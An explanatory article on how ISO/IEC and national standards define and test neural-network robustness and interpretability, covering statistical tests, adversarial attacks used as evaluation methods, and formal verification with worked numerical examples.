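# How national and international standards test the robustness and interpretability of neural networks

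## What do robustness and interpretability mean, and what is a standard?

A neural network is robust if it keeps working when its inputs change, and interpretable if people can understand how it reaches its outputs. Standards for these properties are published documents on how to check a trained network for them. Standards bodies write most of these documents, and legislators and regulators cite them or write their own. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, publish the international standards. They publish jointly on information technology, so many document numbers begin with "ISO/IEC". None of these standards is a law, but some become hard to avoid once a law or contract cites them.

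### What a neural network computes

*Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, Part 1 (ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, 2021), defines a neural network as a network of simple processing elements joined by weighted links. Each element usually multiplies its inputs x₁ to xₙ by the weights on their links, w₁ to wₙ, adds up the products, applies a non-linear function g, such as a threshold, and passes on the result, g(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ). Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Developers then measure accuracy on test data, which *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) defines as data that does not overlap with the training data and is used to assess the final model.

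A high score on that test is good evidence that a neural network will perform well on inputs like those in the test set, but much weaker evidence that it will perform well on other kinds of input or on slightly altered versions of the test inputs.

Images show the second problem best. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. A single element could take these numbers as input, with weights that all have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Changing every number by 0.004, about one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale, would be far too little to see. If the signs of the changes are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the element's sum typically moves by about 0.016. But if somebody matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, nothing cancels, and the sum moves by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004, or about 6, which is nearly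 400 times as far. A real network has many layers and does not respond linearly, so this example is simplified, but the attack works on real networks too. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 refers to demonstrations on object recognition systems, and to research in which the known countermeasures helped only to a certain degree.

With tabular data, an ordinary change in how values are recorded can cause errors. For example, a lender's network takes one row per applicant, listing income, debts and years in the current job. Every row in the test set is complete. After launch, a new web form lets people skip the job question, and the database stores the blank as 0. The network now treats a nurse who skipped the question after twenty years in the job as a new hire. The accuracy measured before launch does not apply to that row, because no test row contained a 0 that meant "unknown".

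### Robustness and the words around it

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 defines robustness as how well an AI system can maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". The same phrase appears in ISO/IEC 22989, the general AI vocabulary that the other texts draw on, and in the December 2025 draft of Part 3 of the robustness series, *Methodology for the use of statistical methods* (DIS 24029-3; ISO/IEC, 2025).

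The word "any" makes this definition very broad, and a note in the 2021 report keeps it broad enough to include hardware failure. *Quality model for AI systems* (ISO/IEC 25059:2023) lists unseen, biased, adversarial and invalid inputs, external interference, and environmental conditions. No test can cover all of these circumstances, since the photograph above alone has 256 to the power 150,528 possible versions, not counting hardware failures such as a broken camera. A mathematical proof, where one is possible, covers more than a test, but only within a region that someone defined beforehand. If the definition is taken literally, probably no network would count as robust, since ISO/IEC 25059 notes that machine-learning systems do not usually give correct results in all observed circumstances.

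The definition states a goal, but the testing documents use a narrower notion of robustness. The 2021 report describes the available methods as providing "partial indicators", each for a different aspect of robustness. The 2025 draft requires an organisation to record the conditions it built the system for and the unusual circumstances it wants to test. For a pass-or-fail verdict, the organisation must also set a threshold in advance, such as the largest acceptable fall in performance. A network that passes is robust to those circumstances, within those conditions and up to that threshold, and a reader needs to know all three to check the claim.

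The first of those items is the domain of use. ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 describes a domain as a region, defined by meaningful criteria, within all the inputs that a system could in theory receive. A perturbation is a specified change to an input, which can be noise over all or part of it or a change of meaning in an image. The draft's running example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Cheap microphones and English technical terms are in-domain difficulties because speakers in Germany use both. Austrian German is out-of-distribution (OOD) input. An Austrian buyer can learn what to expect from tests on Austrian German, even though the recogniser is still not a product for Austria.

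OOD also covers familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions. The draft imagines a recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women and then used where 80% of the speakers are men. Put invented figures on that case: if the system gets 90% of men's utterances right and 96% of women's, overall accuracy drops from 93% to 91.2%, although the network treats every single utterance exactly as before. (The draft is untidy on this point. It counts changed proportions as OOD, and then discusses shifts in distribution under its heading for in-domain robustness.)

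The only term the draft defines for itself is stability, the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations". A network f is stable at an input x if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every perturbation δ in the specified set. Stability is different from robustness, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a lender's network that rejects every applicant is perfectly stable but useless. In some cases, the output should also change. If someone adds a cheerful sentence to the end of a product review, a network that scores sentiment should become more confident that the review is positive, or at least not much less confident.

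An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the network answer wrongly, like the photograph with the matched signs. The draft classifies resistance to such inputs as in-domain robustness. Testers cannot substitute random noise for adversarial examples because, as the arithmetic above shows, noise of the same size per pixel may barely change the network's output.

ISO/IEC 25059, which extends an older family of software quality models to AI, places robustness under reliability. Functional correctness, meaning how far a system gives the right results with the precision needed, comes under functional suitability instead. An evaluator who follows the model therefore has to report the two separately, and cannot substitute a good accuracy figure for a missing robustness figure. ISO/IEC warns that robustness and functional correctness can trade off against each other.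 The standard defines robustness as the "degree to which" a system maintains functional correctness, which suits measurement better than a yes-or-no verdict. The definition also reasonably avoids the word "performance", which in ISO/IEC 22989 means any "measurable result", whether of an organisation or a model.

CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the European printing of the draft second edition, keeps the definition of robustness word for word. It still lists robustness under reliability, alongside faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. Voting on the draft closed on 12 March 2026.

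### Interpretability and explainability

The vocabulary for interpretability is much less settled. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (ISO/IEC TS 6254, 2025) defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". It has no entry for "interpretability" alone, but it does define intrinsic interpretability, which a model has when its own structure or content contains its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. A credit score that adds points under five written rules has this property, but a network with millions of weights normally does not, even if its owner publishes every weight, because the definition requires that people can both access and understand the information. ISO/IEC calls a model without this property an opaque box.

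Intrinsic interpretability is a property of the model, while explainability depends on the audience and can come from outside the model. Explanations from outside the model are usually post-hoc, meaning they come from analysing the model after training. They can be local, covering a single prediction, or global, covering the model's general behaviour.

Under ISO/IEC TS 6254, an explanation expresses either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that did affect the decision. A justification gives grounds that would have been enough for the decision, with no assumption about what actually drove it. If a lender's network turns down an applicant because of a postcode, but the applicant's debts would have been reason enough on their own, "Your debts are too high" is a justification and therefore counts as an explanation. An explanation in this sense need not be faithful,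 meaning that it need not match what the model computed.

Other texts define explainability differently. According to *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, an article from the French telecoms company Orange, ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as a system's property of expressing the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. Under that definition the system itself must express the factors, whereas TS 6254 also accepts an analyst studying the model with separate tools. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, uses a broader definition. In the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, an explanation of an outcome has to be in everyday language. If a person took a meaningful part in the decision, it also has to cover how and why that person reached a judgement, which no analysis of a network's weights could show. ISO/IEC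 acknowledges that some people use "interpretability" for what TS 6254 calls explainability, and it uses "explainability" as the umbrella term so that readers can apply the document to legal requirements under either name. Anyone comparing two national rules has to compare their definitions, because the terms are not used consistently.

### Kinds of document and their force

| Document | Who issues it | What force it has |
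|---|---|---|
| Technical report (TR) | International or European standards committee | Informative: background and no requirements |
| Technical specification (TS) | The same committees | Can hold requirements; suits a subject too unsettled for a full standard |
| International Standard | ISO and IEC, after a vote of national bodies | Voluntary, unless a law or contract calls for it |
| National standard | A country's standards body | Voluntary in the same way; often an international text under a national number |
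| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the European Commission's request | Voluntary, but can give a presumption of conformity with an EU law |
| Regulator's guidance | A regulator | Shows how the regulator reads the law; not law itself |
| Law | A legislature | Binding |

Robustness has reached a higher level of standardization than explainability. The robustness series began with a technical report in 2021 and added an International Standard on formal verification, ISO/IEC 24029-2, in 2023. Its statistical part is now in draft. The explainability document is a technical specification rather than an International Standard.

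The verb in each sentence of a document shows how binding that sentence is. The ISO/IEC Directives, the drafting rules for all these committees, reserve "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "can" for possibilities. Under ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, the organisation "shall" fix a threshold before the assessment, "should" carry out a last robustness assessment when it retires a network, and "can" use a separate risk-management standard alongside. An organisation that skips the last assessment can therefore still claim to have followed the document, but not if it picked the threshold after seeing the results.

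A clause that uses "shall" can still require very little. The draft requires a threshold and a written justification for it, but does not set a number. Two manufacturers could choose limits of 2% and 20% for the fall in accuracy, and both could conform if each can justify its choice on the basis of the task, the context and good practice.

### Who writes them, and how countries adopt them

ISO and IEC run a joint technical committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 handles AI. SC 42's members are national standards bodies, which send experts and vote. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists 44 published SC 42 standards and 48 in preparation as of July 2026. Its European counterpart is JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, with 18 published and 35 in preparation.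 JTC 21 adopts international texts where they fit and writes its own primarily to support EU legislation, such as EN 18286:2026 on quality management for the purposes of the EU's AI Act.

JTC 1 also has a working group on trustworthiness, WG 13, which is separate from SC 42 and keeps an inventory of work on the subject across committees (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). A general trustworthiness vocabulary, TS 5723, has its own entry for robustness (ISO/IEC, 2022). A contract that refers to "the ISO/IEC definition of robustness" therefore needs to specify the document number.

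A country can adopt an international standard unchanged, and European countries often must. CEN approved the AI quality model without modification on 1 August 2024. Under the European edition, ISO/IEC (2024), numbered EN ISO/IEC 25059:2024, the national bodies of 34 countries had until February 2025 to make it a national standard and withdraw any standard that conflicted with it. These countries include several outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Serbia. Australia is under no such rule but adopted the same text as Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 25059:2024* (2024) in June 2024, before the European edition appeared.

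The same text can have a different status depending on which standards body publishes it. BSI's *PD ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025) is the British edition of the explainability text, and "PD" stands for "Published Document", a step below a British Standard. Danish Standards publishes the same text as *DS/ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025) and labels it "DS-information".

A national body can also adopt an international standard with changes. ISO and IEC's guide to adoption, Guide 21, calls the national text "identical" or "modified". In a modified text, the national body has made technical changes and must identify and explain them. Texts that depart further or leave their changes unmarked are "not equivalent". The list of changes matters more than the shared standard number, because a test report written to a modified standard may not cover everything in the original.

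A dated adoption stays with one edition even when the international text is revised. ISO/IEC (2025) held a vote, which closed in November 2025, on a first amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 that adds terms such as "large language model" and "foundation model". ISO/IEC (2025) had registered a second amendment in October. The European version of the new quality model is planned for publication in July 2027. Until a national body adopts the new edition, its readers will be using the 2023 text.

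## How is robustness tested on samples of data?

The 2021 overview, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, sorts methods for checking a network into three groups. Statistical methods run the network on datasets and calculate metrics. Formal methods prove a property for every input in a region, and empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. For example, engineers at a bottling plant that uses a network to detect cracks could count the cracked bottles it misses in dim light, and prove that darkening a given picture by up to 5% never changes its answer. They could also ask experienced inspectors to watch the line for a month and judge the results.

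Counting missed bottles and watching the line are both forms of observation, but ISO/IEC separates them because a second laboratory with the same dataset should get the same count, whereas two inspectors may disagree. It expects evaluators to combine the two methods, and it warns that test inputs are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee anything about performance. CEN-CENELEC published the same overview in Europe as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1* (2023), also a technical report.

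The overview's workflow starts with a robustness goal and a metric. The evaluators then write a testing protocol, run the tests, analyse and interpret the outcome, and decide whether the network meets the goal. If it doesn't, they go back to an earlier step and may change the metrics. Changing the metrics is sensible during development, but it makes the result weak evidence for a buyer, because an evaluator who can do so after every failure will probably find a metric that the network passes.

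### The metric comes before the fog

A robustness test can give a misleading result if its metric is unsuitable. In ISO/IEC TS 4213, the specification on measuring classifiers, ISO (2022) warns that accuracy alone can mislead when one class is much more common than the others. In an invented example, 100 of 2,000 road images show a pedestrian. A network finds 90 of the pedestrians in clear weather, with 60 false alarms, but only 40 in fog, with 20 false alarms. Its accuracy falls only from 96.5% to 96%, even though it misses 60 pedestrians in fog, compared with 10 in clear weather.

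| Metric | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: correct answers out of all answers | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Precision: real pedestrians out of all alarms | 60% | 67% |
| Recall: pedestrians found out of all pedestrians | 90% | 40% |
| F1 score: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 72% | 50% |

In fog, the network's accuracy falls by half a point and its precision improves, but it misses six in ten pedestrians, up from one in ten. A manufacturer that measured only accuracy would report that the network is almost perfectly robust to fog.

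The draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, therefore requires metrics that suit the task, and it refers to other documents for them, some of which are unfinished. For classification, regression, clustering and recommendation it refers to TS 4213, but the 2022 text covers only classification. A replacement that ISO registered as a draft on 29 May 2026 covers all four. For language tasks it refers to ISO/IEC 23282, which ISO's catalogue lists as a committee draft, an earlier stage. Until those texts are final, a company whose network predicts a number, such as a braking distance, can use root mean square error and maximum error, which the 2021 overview describes. One dangerously wrong prediction in ten thousand can produce a large maximum error while barely changing the root mean square error.

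### What an organisation has to do, and when

ISO/IEC closed the vote on DIS 24029-3 on 28 April 2026 but still lists it as under development, so its requirements can change. As drafted, they apply throughout a neural network's life cycle.

| Stage | Requirements ("shall") | Recommendations ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Specify robustness objectives and metrics; set thresholds and justify them, or set them in the next stage from a baseline test | Start from the domain of use and work out the perturbations; describe their type, variability and intensity |
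| Design and development | Describe the data; set new thresholds for newly found risks | |
| Verification and validation | Cover as much of the domain as possible; test each part against its threshold; test perturbations separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations | Keep test data independent in meaning from training data |
| Deployment | Account for changes of arithmetic in any assessment made at this stage | Check that new hardware or software does not break the thresholds |
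| Operation | Regularly collect representative data and retest against the same thresholds, as often as the risk demands | |
| Continuous learning | Test the updated network on both old and new data, and keep the results | |
| Re-evaluation | Repeat the original tests; document how the network and the domain have changed | Use data that represents the domain as it is now |
| Retirement | | Make a final assessment |

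The deployment row covers rounding faults, which are easy to miss. Developers often train a network with 32-bit numbers and then convert it to 8-bit numbers so that it fits on a cheap chip. The rounding can change the network's answer when two answers scored almost equally, so test results from the laboratory version may not apply to the product.

Combinations of perturbations are harder to test because there are so many. Ten perturbations make 45 pairs and 120 triples, and the draft calls for "meaningful" combinations without defining the word. For a road camera, fog with darkness is an obvious choice, but an organisation could leave out a less obvious combination, such as fog with a scratched lens and a low sun, and still conform.

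The organisation also has to record whether it is testing in-domain or out-of-distribution robustness. The same perturbation can be either, depending on the product. Fog is in-domain for a car camera sold in Hamburg but out-of-distribution for a camera built for a warehouse. If the car camera fails in fog, it has a defect, whereas the warehouse camera may only need a warning in its manual.

A system can also achieve robustness by organisational means, such as handing control to an operator when it detects unfamiliar input. The draft then lets the organisation assess how well the system detects such input instead of assessing the network's answers. A network that performs very poorly in fog could therefore pass if it detects fog reliably.

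### Five measures, and two verdicts on one network

Performance drop is the simplest of the draft's five kinds of measure. For example, a network might label 1,920 of 2,000 road images correctly, or 96%. After the testers add fog to the same images in software, it labels 1,800 correctly, or 90%. The drop is 6 percentage points, so the network fails if the organisation had set a threshold of 5 points.

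In a targeted test, testers check each answer separately. Here they check stability, meaning whether the label stays the same when fog appears. Of the 2,000 labels, 130 change from right to wrong, 10 from wrong to right, and 10 from one wrong label to another. These 150 changes give a failure rate of 7.5%, so the network passes with a threshold of 10%.

Both verdicts conform to the draft, because the organisation chooses the measure and the threshold. With equal thresholds, the targeted test of stability would be harder to pass than the accuracy test. Accuracy cannot drop unless answers change, so the failure rate is never smaller than the drop in accuracy. The leniency comes entirely from the 10% limit, so an assessor who receives a pass certificate for this network should first ask for the written justification of that limit.

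There is also the matter of luck. Another 2,000 images from the same source would have given slightly different counts. The usual 95% interval for the drop, calculated from the paired answers, runs from 4.9 to 7.1 points, so the true drop could lie just under the 5-point threshold. With 200 images in the same proportions the interval would run from 2.4 to 9.6 points, which is nearly useless for a decision at 5. The draft compares the measured value with the threshold and requires neither a confidence interval nor a minimum sample size. In this respect it is weaker than the 2021 overview, in which an appropriate statistical test comes before the decision. TS 4213 even lists a suitable one, the McNemar test, which compares the 130 answers that got worse with the 10 that got better. (It would show that fog really does harm this network, but not that the harm exceeds 5 points.)

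Targeted tests often need no labels, which is a large practical advantage. To check a text classifier against typing errors, testers can swap neighbouring letters at random and see whether the output changes, without knowing the right answer. The draft takes this example from CheckList, a published method for testing language models, along with another test that adds a random web address to the end of a social media post. The drawback is that a changed answer counts as a failure even when it changes from wrong to right, as it did for ten of the foggy images.

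Separability measures estimate how large a perturbation must be to change the decision. Suppose the score of the winning class leads the runner-up by a margin m, and this lead shrinks by at most L per unit of change in the input. Then no perturbation smaller than m/L can change the answer. With m = 2 and L = 4, the network is safe up to a distance of 0.5. Because L is a maximum over infinitely many nearby inputs, the method that the draft cites samples some of them and estimates L using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima. If the estimate of L is 4 but the true value is 10, the safe distance is only 0.2 instead of 0.5.

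*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) criticises an earlier method of the same type because its supposed lower bound is often higher than a known upper bound. When this happens, there is an adversarial example inside the region that the estimate marks as safe.

Curvature analysis tests robustness indirectly, by treating the network's outputs as points on a surface and measuring how sharply the surface bends, on the theory that a simpler surface means a more robust network. According to the draft, this depends on an assumption about the shape of the data, which a tester would have to justify.

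The draft recommends using separability and curvature to compare models and advises against treating either as an absolute assessment of robustness. A developer can use them to choose between two networks, but should not cite them as evidence that the chosen network is robust. Given the record of the lower bounds, it would be better for the draft to require this limit than to recommend it.

The remaining kind of measure estimates the probability of failure. The draft allows a network to be judged robust if this probability is below a critical value fixed beforehand. The same clause lists two measures of uncertainty. Shannon entropy is low when a network puts nearly all its confidence in one answer. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network repeatedly with different random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. The draft links low values to robustness, which is risky because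 a network that labels every image "bus" with 100% confidence also has an entropy of zero.

### Which data fits which measure

The draft distinguishes three types of dataset. A common dataset is an ordinary collection that represents the domain, and testers apply automatic changes to it. Instance-level contrastive data consists of pairs that should differ only in the property under test, such as the same street with and without fog. Set-level contrastive data consists of two collections, one normal and one abnormal, which can differ in size and origin.

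The fog example used pairs of clear and foggy images. Suppose the manufacturer had instead photographed 2,000 clear scenes in June and 2,000 foggy ones in November. It could still calculate the 6-point drop, but not the 7.5% failure rate, because no foggy image would have a matching clear one. The margin of error on the drop would also grow from about 1.1 to 1.6 points. The November images would differ in more than fog, because the trees would be bare, the sun would be lower and people would be wearing coats. The draft requires that the main difference between the two sets be the one under test, which is difficult with real weather.

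Simulated fog may lack features of real fog, such as the glare around headlights or the drops on the lens. Separate sets can test robustness to real fog, but the results are less precise than those from pairs with simulated fog. A careful manufacturer would want both kinds of test, although the draft only calls for it to document and justify its choice.

In its advice on data, the draft describes bootstrap resampling and cross-validation, in which developers retrain the network on different selections of the data and see how much performance varies. These methods show whether the training procedure gives consistent results, but they do not test the particular network that a customer buys.

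### How many passes are enough?

Suppose a network fails on a share p of inputs, and testers try n independent ones. The probability that they see no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean run leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. So if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

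After 2,000 passes in a row, the true failure rate could still be 0.15%, or one input in 667. To show a rate below one in a million, a manufacturer needs about three million passes in a row. One failure raises this to about 4.7 million tests.

The trials must also be independent. Three million video frames from a hundred drives are not independent trials, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Labelling three million images at five seconds each takes more than 4,000 hours.

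Perturbing one image repeatedly in software takes much less work, since the tester only has to check whether the network's answer stays the same. But plain sampling becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Webb and colleagues addressed this with multi-level splitting, an older technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They gave each perturbed input a score that reaches zero when the network fails. The procedure might start with 10,000 random perturbations and keep the 10% closest to failure. It copies these until there are 10,000 again, moves each copy in small random steps that never take it further from failure than the cutoff, and again keeps the closest 10%. Each round divides the remaining probability by ten, so a one-in-a-trillion event becomes a chain of twelve one-in-ten events, which are easy to measure.

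One test of splitting used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network had at least one violation and 328 had none. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling with ten billion draws found no violation for 8 of the 172, and a run took about three minutes, compared with three seconds for splitting. Those eight misses are unsurprising because, by the 3/n rule, ten billion draws without a violation are still consistent with a failure rate of three in ten billion. On an image network with about two million parameters, splitting took five to fifteen minutes per estimate, compared with about an hour for plain sampling with five million draws.

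In another of their experiments, they tracked a digit-reading network as it was trained to be robust to perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Robustness at 0.2 also improved, but robustness at 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds of training. A pass at one size of perturbation therefore does not guarantee a pass at a larger one, and a certificate means little unless it states the size tested.

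*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns this kind of estimate into a pass-or-fail test. The user chooses a critical probability and a limit on the risk of passing a network whose failure probability is higher. The algorithm can work with as few as two samples. At each step it discards the sample furthest from failure and generates a replacement that is closer. The network passes unless all the samples become failures within a fixed number of steps. For a critical probability of 10⁻³⁰ and a risk of 1%, the test allows up to 167 steps, each of which typically needs about 50 runs of the network. At the same risk, plain sampling would need about 4.6 × 10³⁰ runs without a failure, since ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6. The risk limit holds exactly only if each replacement is independent of the other samples, which the algorithm achieves only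 approximately.

Tit and colleagues compared their statistical test with exact verification on 225 cases, made up of five properties for each of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. The exact method proved the property in 107 cases, rejected it in 112 and was inconclusive in 6. The statistical test passed all 107 proven cases, but it also passed 9 of the 112 rejected ones, at a critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. The violations in those nine cases are so rare that random noise would practically never cause them. An engineer could reasonably accept that if the concern is sensor noise, but not if it is an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random.

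They also tested larger image networks by adding random noise to 100 photographs that each network had classified correctly, with the critical probability set at 10⁻¹⁵. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, passed on 81 of its photographs when the noise was at most 0.02 per pixel, and on 59 when it was at most 0.06. The test took about 1,200 to 1,500 runs per photograph. A later paper in this line of research, *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023), speeds up the estimate by using the network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in each input.

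The draft cites both methods and correctly states that they do not give guarantees, but it overstates their coverage when it says they "can explore the entire input space". Every region has some chance of being sampled, but the nine cases show that this chance can be of little use. A failure probability of 10⁻¹⁵ around each of 100 photographs also describes only those photographs. For the millions of others that a product's camera will take, the 3/n rule applies again, with n = 100.

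### What recent corruption tests add

Researchers usually test image networks against natural disturbances with ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted photographs. *SwordBench* (2026) describes 19 corruptions in it, including fog, frost and several kinds of noise, each at five levels of severity. Increasing the severity of one type of corruption generally lowers accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026), a study of image classifiers that first identify human-readable features and then name the object, accuracy fell steadily as blur, noise, fog and compression increased.

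Severity is a much worse guide to accuracy loss when comparing different types of corruption. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 models that answer questions about images. They used 42 corruptions at three levels of severity and 7 simple changes such as flipping the picture, 133 settings in all. On a benchmark of visual questions, severe darkening lowered the accuracy of nine of the models by an average of 1.6 points. Mild glass blur, which is far less noticeable, lowered it by 8.1 points. The largest drops, of up to 34 points, came from resizing and elastic distortion. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 corruptions at their highest level.

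Depending on the model, between 64% and 90% of mild corruptions reduced performance by a point or less, so an average over all 133 settings would hide the few that matter. This supports the draft's requirement to test perturbations separately. It also exposes a weakness in the inception stage, when the organisation lists the perturbations it expects to be difficult, usually before anyone has tested the network. An engineer who judges perturbations by how they look would list darkness and heavy noise, but might never think of the software that resizes each image before it reaches the network.

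Saxena and colleagues also ran every model with no image at all, a check that the draft lacks. On a set of harder, exam-style questions, the model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with the images and 24.4% without them, so the images were worth only 7.1 points. Its worst drop under any corruption was 7.4 points, which removed the whole benefit of the images even though it was much smaller than the model's worst drop of 26.3 points on the visual questions. A small drop can mean that the network handles bad input well or that it was barely using the input. Dividing the drop by the benefit of the image separates the two cases, and any organisation that follows the draft could add this step with little extra work.

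Other recent work supports reporting robustness separately from accuracy. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test of 14 corruptions on seven benchmarks in which the two were only weakly correlated. According to *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025), moderate degradation can sometimes raise accuracy. Its benchmark, Bench-C, therefore tracks changes in correctness, uncertainty and confidence together. The fog example shows on a small scale why this is useful. Ten newly correct answers cancelled out ten newly wrong ones, so the performance drop reflected only 120 of the 150 changes.

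Testers still have to judge how intense the corruption should be. SwordBench leaves out the highest level of ImageNet-C because it alters the images too drastically. That is reasonable in a research paper, but a car manufacturer that did the same might fail to test for the worst winter weather its cars will face. The draft recommends, but does not require, that testers justify the intensity they choose.

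### Does the draft overstate resistance to attack?

The draft's two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness suggests fixing a maximum perturbation and calculating how often the network misclassifies inputs perturbed within that limit. For creating the perturbations, it lists the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) and, oddly, a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. FGSM applies the sign-matching from the photograph example to a whole network, moving every pixel by the full permitted amount in a single step. PGD takes many small steps, recalculates the directions each time, and brings the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it.

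Tit and colleagues criticise testing by attack because a successful attack shows that the network is not robust, but "a failure says nothing about the property". Suppose 700 of 1,000 images have an adversarial example within the limit, and FGSM finds one for 300 images while PGD finds one for 600. The reported robustness is 70% with FGSM and 40% with PGD, but the true figure is 30%. Any such error overestimates robustness, because an attack can miss adversarial examples but cannot report false ones.

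A network can resist gradient-based attacks without being robust. If it rounds each pixel value before processing it, tiny changes usually have no effect on the output, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to follow. Other attacks may still succeed, such as reusing adversarial examples made for a similar network without the rounding. A manufacturer could add rounding in good faith, see the FGSM score improve, and wrongly conclude that its network had become robust.

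The uncertainty can be large. Tit and colleagues compared their random-noise test with a fast but incomplete proof method on networks that read handwritten digits. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, the proof method certified 22% of the images, and the random-noise test passed 85%. The actual share of images that are safe from attack lies between these two figures. A weak attack would give a figure near the top of that range, and a reader could not tell this from the draft's clause.

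The best reply is that the clause only says what an organisation "can" do and introduces its list with "such as", so a stronger attack is equally acceptable. A fixed list of approved attacks would soon be out of date. The draft also requires organisations to document any algorithm they use to transform the data, so a reader can find out whether the testers took one step or a thousand. Part 2 of the series covers proofs, which can rule out adversarial examples altogether where a proof is feasible.

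This reply shows that both good and bad adversarial tests can conform to the draft. An organisation could run FGSM once, document it accurately, meet its own threshold and describe the network as robust to adversarial examples. Expert readers would see the problem in the documentation, but most buyers would not. The draft would avoid most of this problem, without fixing the list of attacks, if it required organisations to report the result as an upper limit on robustness and to try at least one attack that does not depend on the network's gradients.

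## When can robustness be proved?

A proof can settle questions that tests on samples leave open. The international standard on such proofs is Part 2 of the robustness series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). SC 42 and JTC 21 prepared it together. It describes formal verification in three steps. An organisation builds an exact mathematical model of the network, states a requirement in mathematical form, and uses a formal method to check whether the model meets it. The method returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

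### A proof small enough to do by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

y = h₁ − 0.5h₂

Each hidden unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The network assigns class A when y is above 0. For the input (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1, so y = 0.5 and the network assigns class A. Does the class stay the same if each of the two input values can change by up to 0.2?

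Interval arithmetic tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the network. Here x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0.6 and 1.4. The lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ gives y = 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, and the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂ gives y = 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1. This range includes values on both sides of 0, so the result is inconclusive.

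The range is too wide because no single input produces both extremes. h₁ is 0.6 only when x₁ is 0.8, while h₂ is 1.4 only when x₁ is 1.2. An exact method keeps track of this. Both units stay active, meaning above 0, throughout the region, so the max has no effect and

y = (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5(x₁ + x₂) = 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂.

The value of y is smallest at (0.8, 0.2), where y = 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. This proves that every input in the region gets class A.

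If each input can move by 0.3, the region includes the point (0.7, 0.3), where h₁ = 0.4, h₂ = 1 and y = −0.1. This counterexample proves that the network is not stable over the region. For moves of up to ε, the minimum of y is 0.5 − 2ε, so the network is stable for every ε below 0.25. In its 2021 overview, ISO/IEC calls such a limit a "maximum stable space". Just beyond this limit, random tests can easily miss the failures. At ε = 0.26, only about one point in a thousand gets the wrong class, and 1,000 random tests would miss all of these points more than a third of the time.

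A method is sound if it never claims to have proved something false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, since the output range it computes can be wider than the true range but never narrower. Soundness matters more to a buyer, because an unsound method can certify a network that fails, while an incomplete one may only waste time.

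### What an organisation has to state

ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires that the domain be determined by clearly defined attributes. For a face detector, these could include a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels and the share of the face that must be visible.

A property can be local or global. A local property covers the inputs near one sample, such as all the images made by rotating one photograph of a car by up to 5 degrees. Proving it for one photograph does not prove it for another. A global property covers all possible inputs. Such properties are easier to specify when each input variable has a meaning, as in a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions.

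The standard describes four properties, and the small network can illustrate three of them.

| Property | Question | Answer for the small network, with moves of up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Does the output stay the same over the domain? | Yes, it is always class A |
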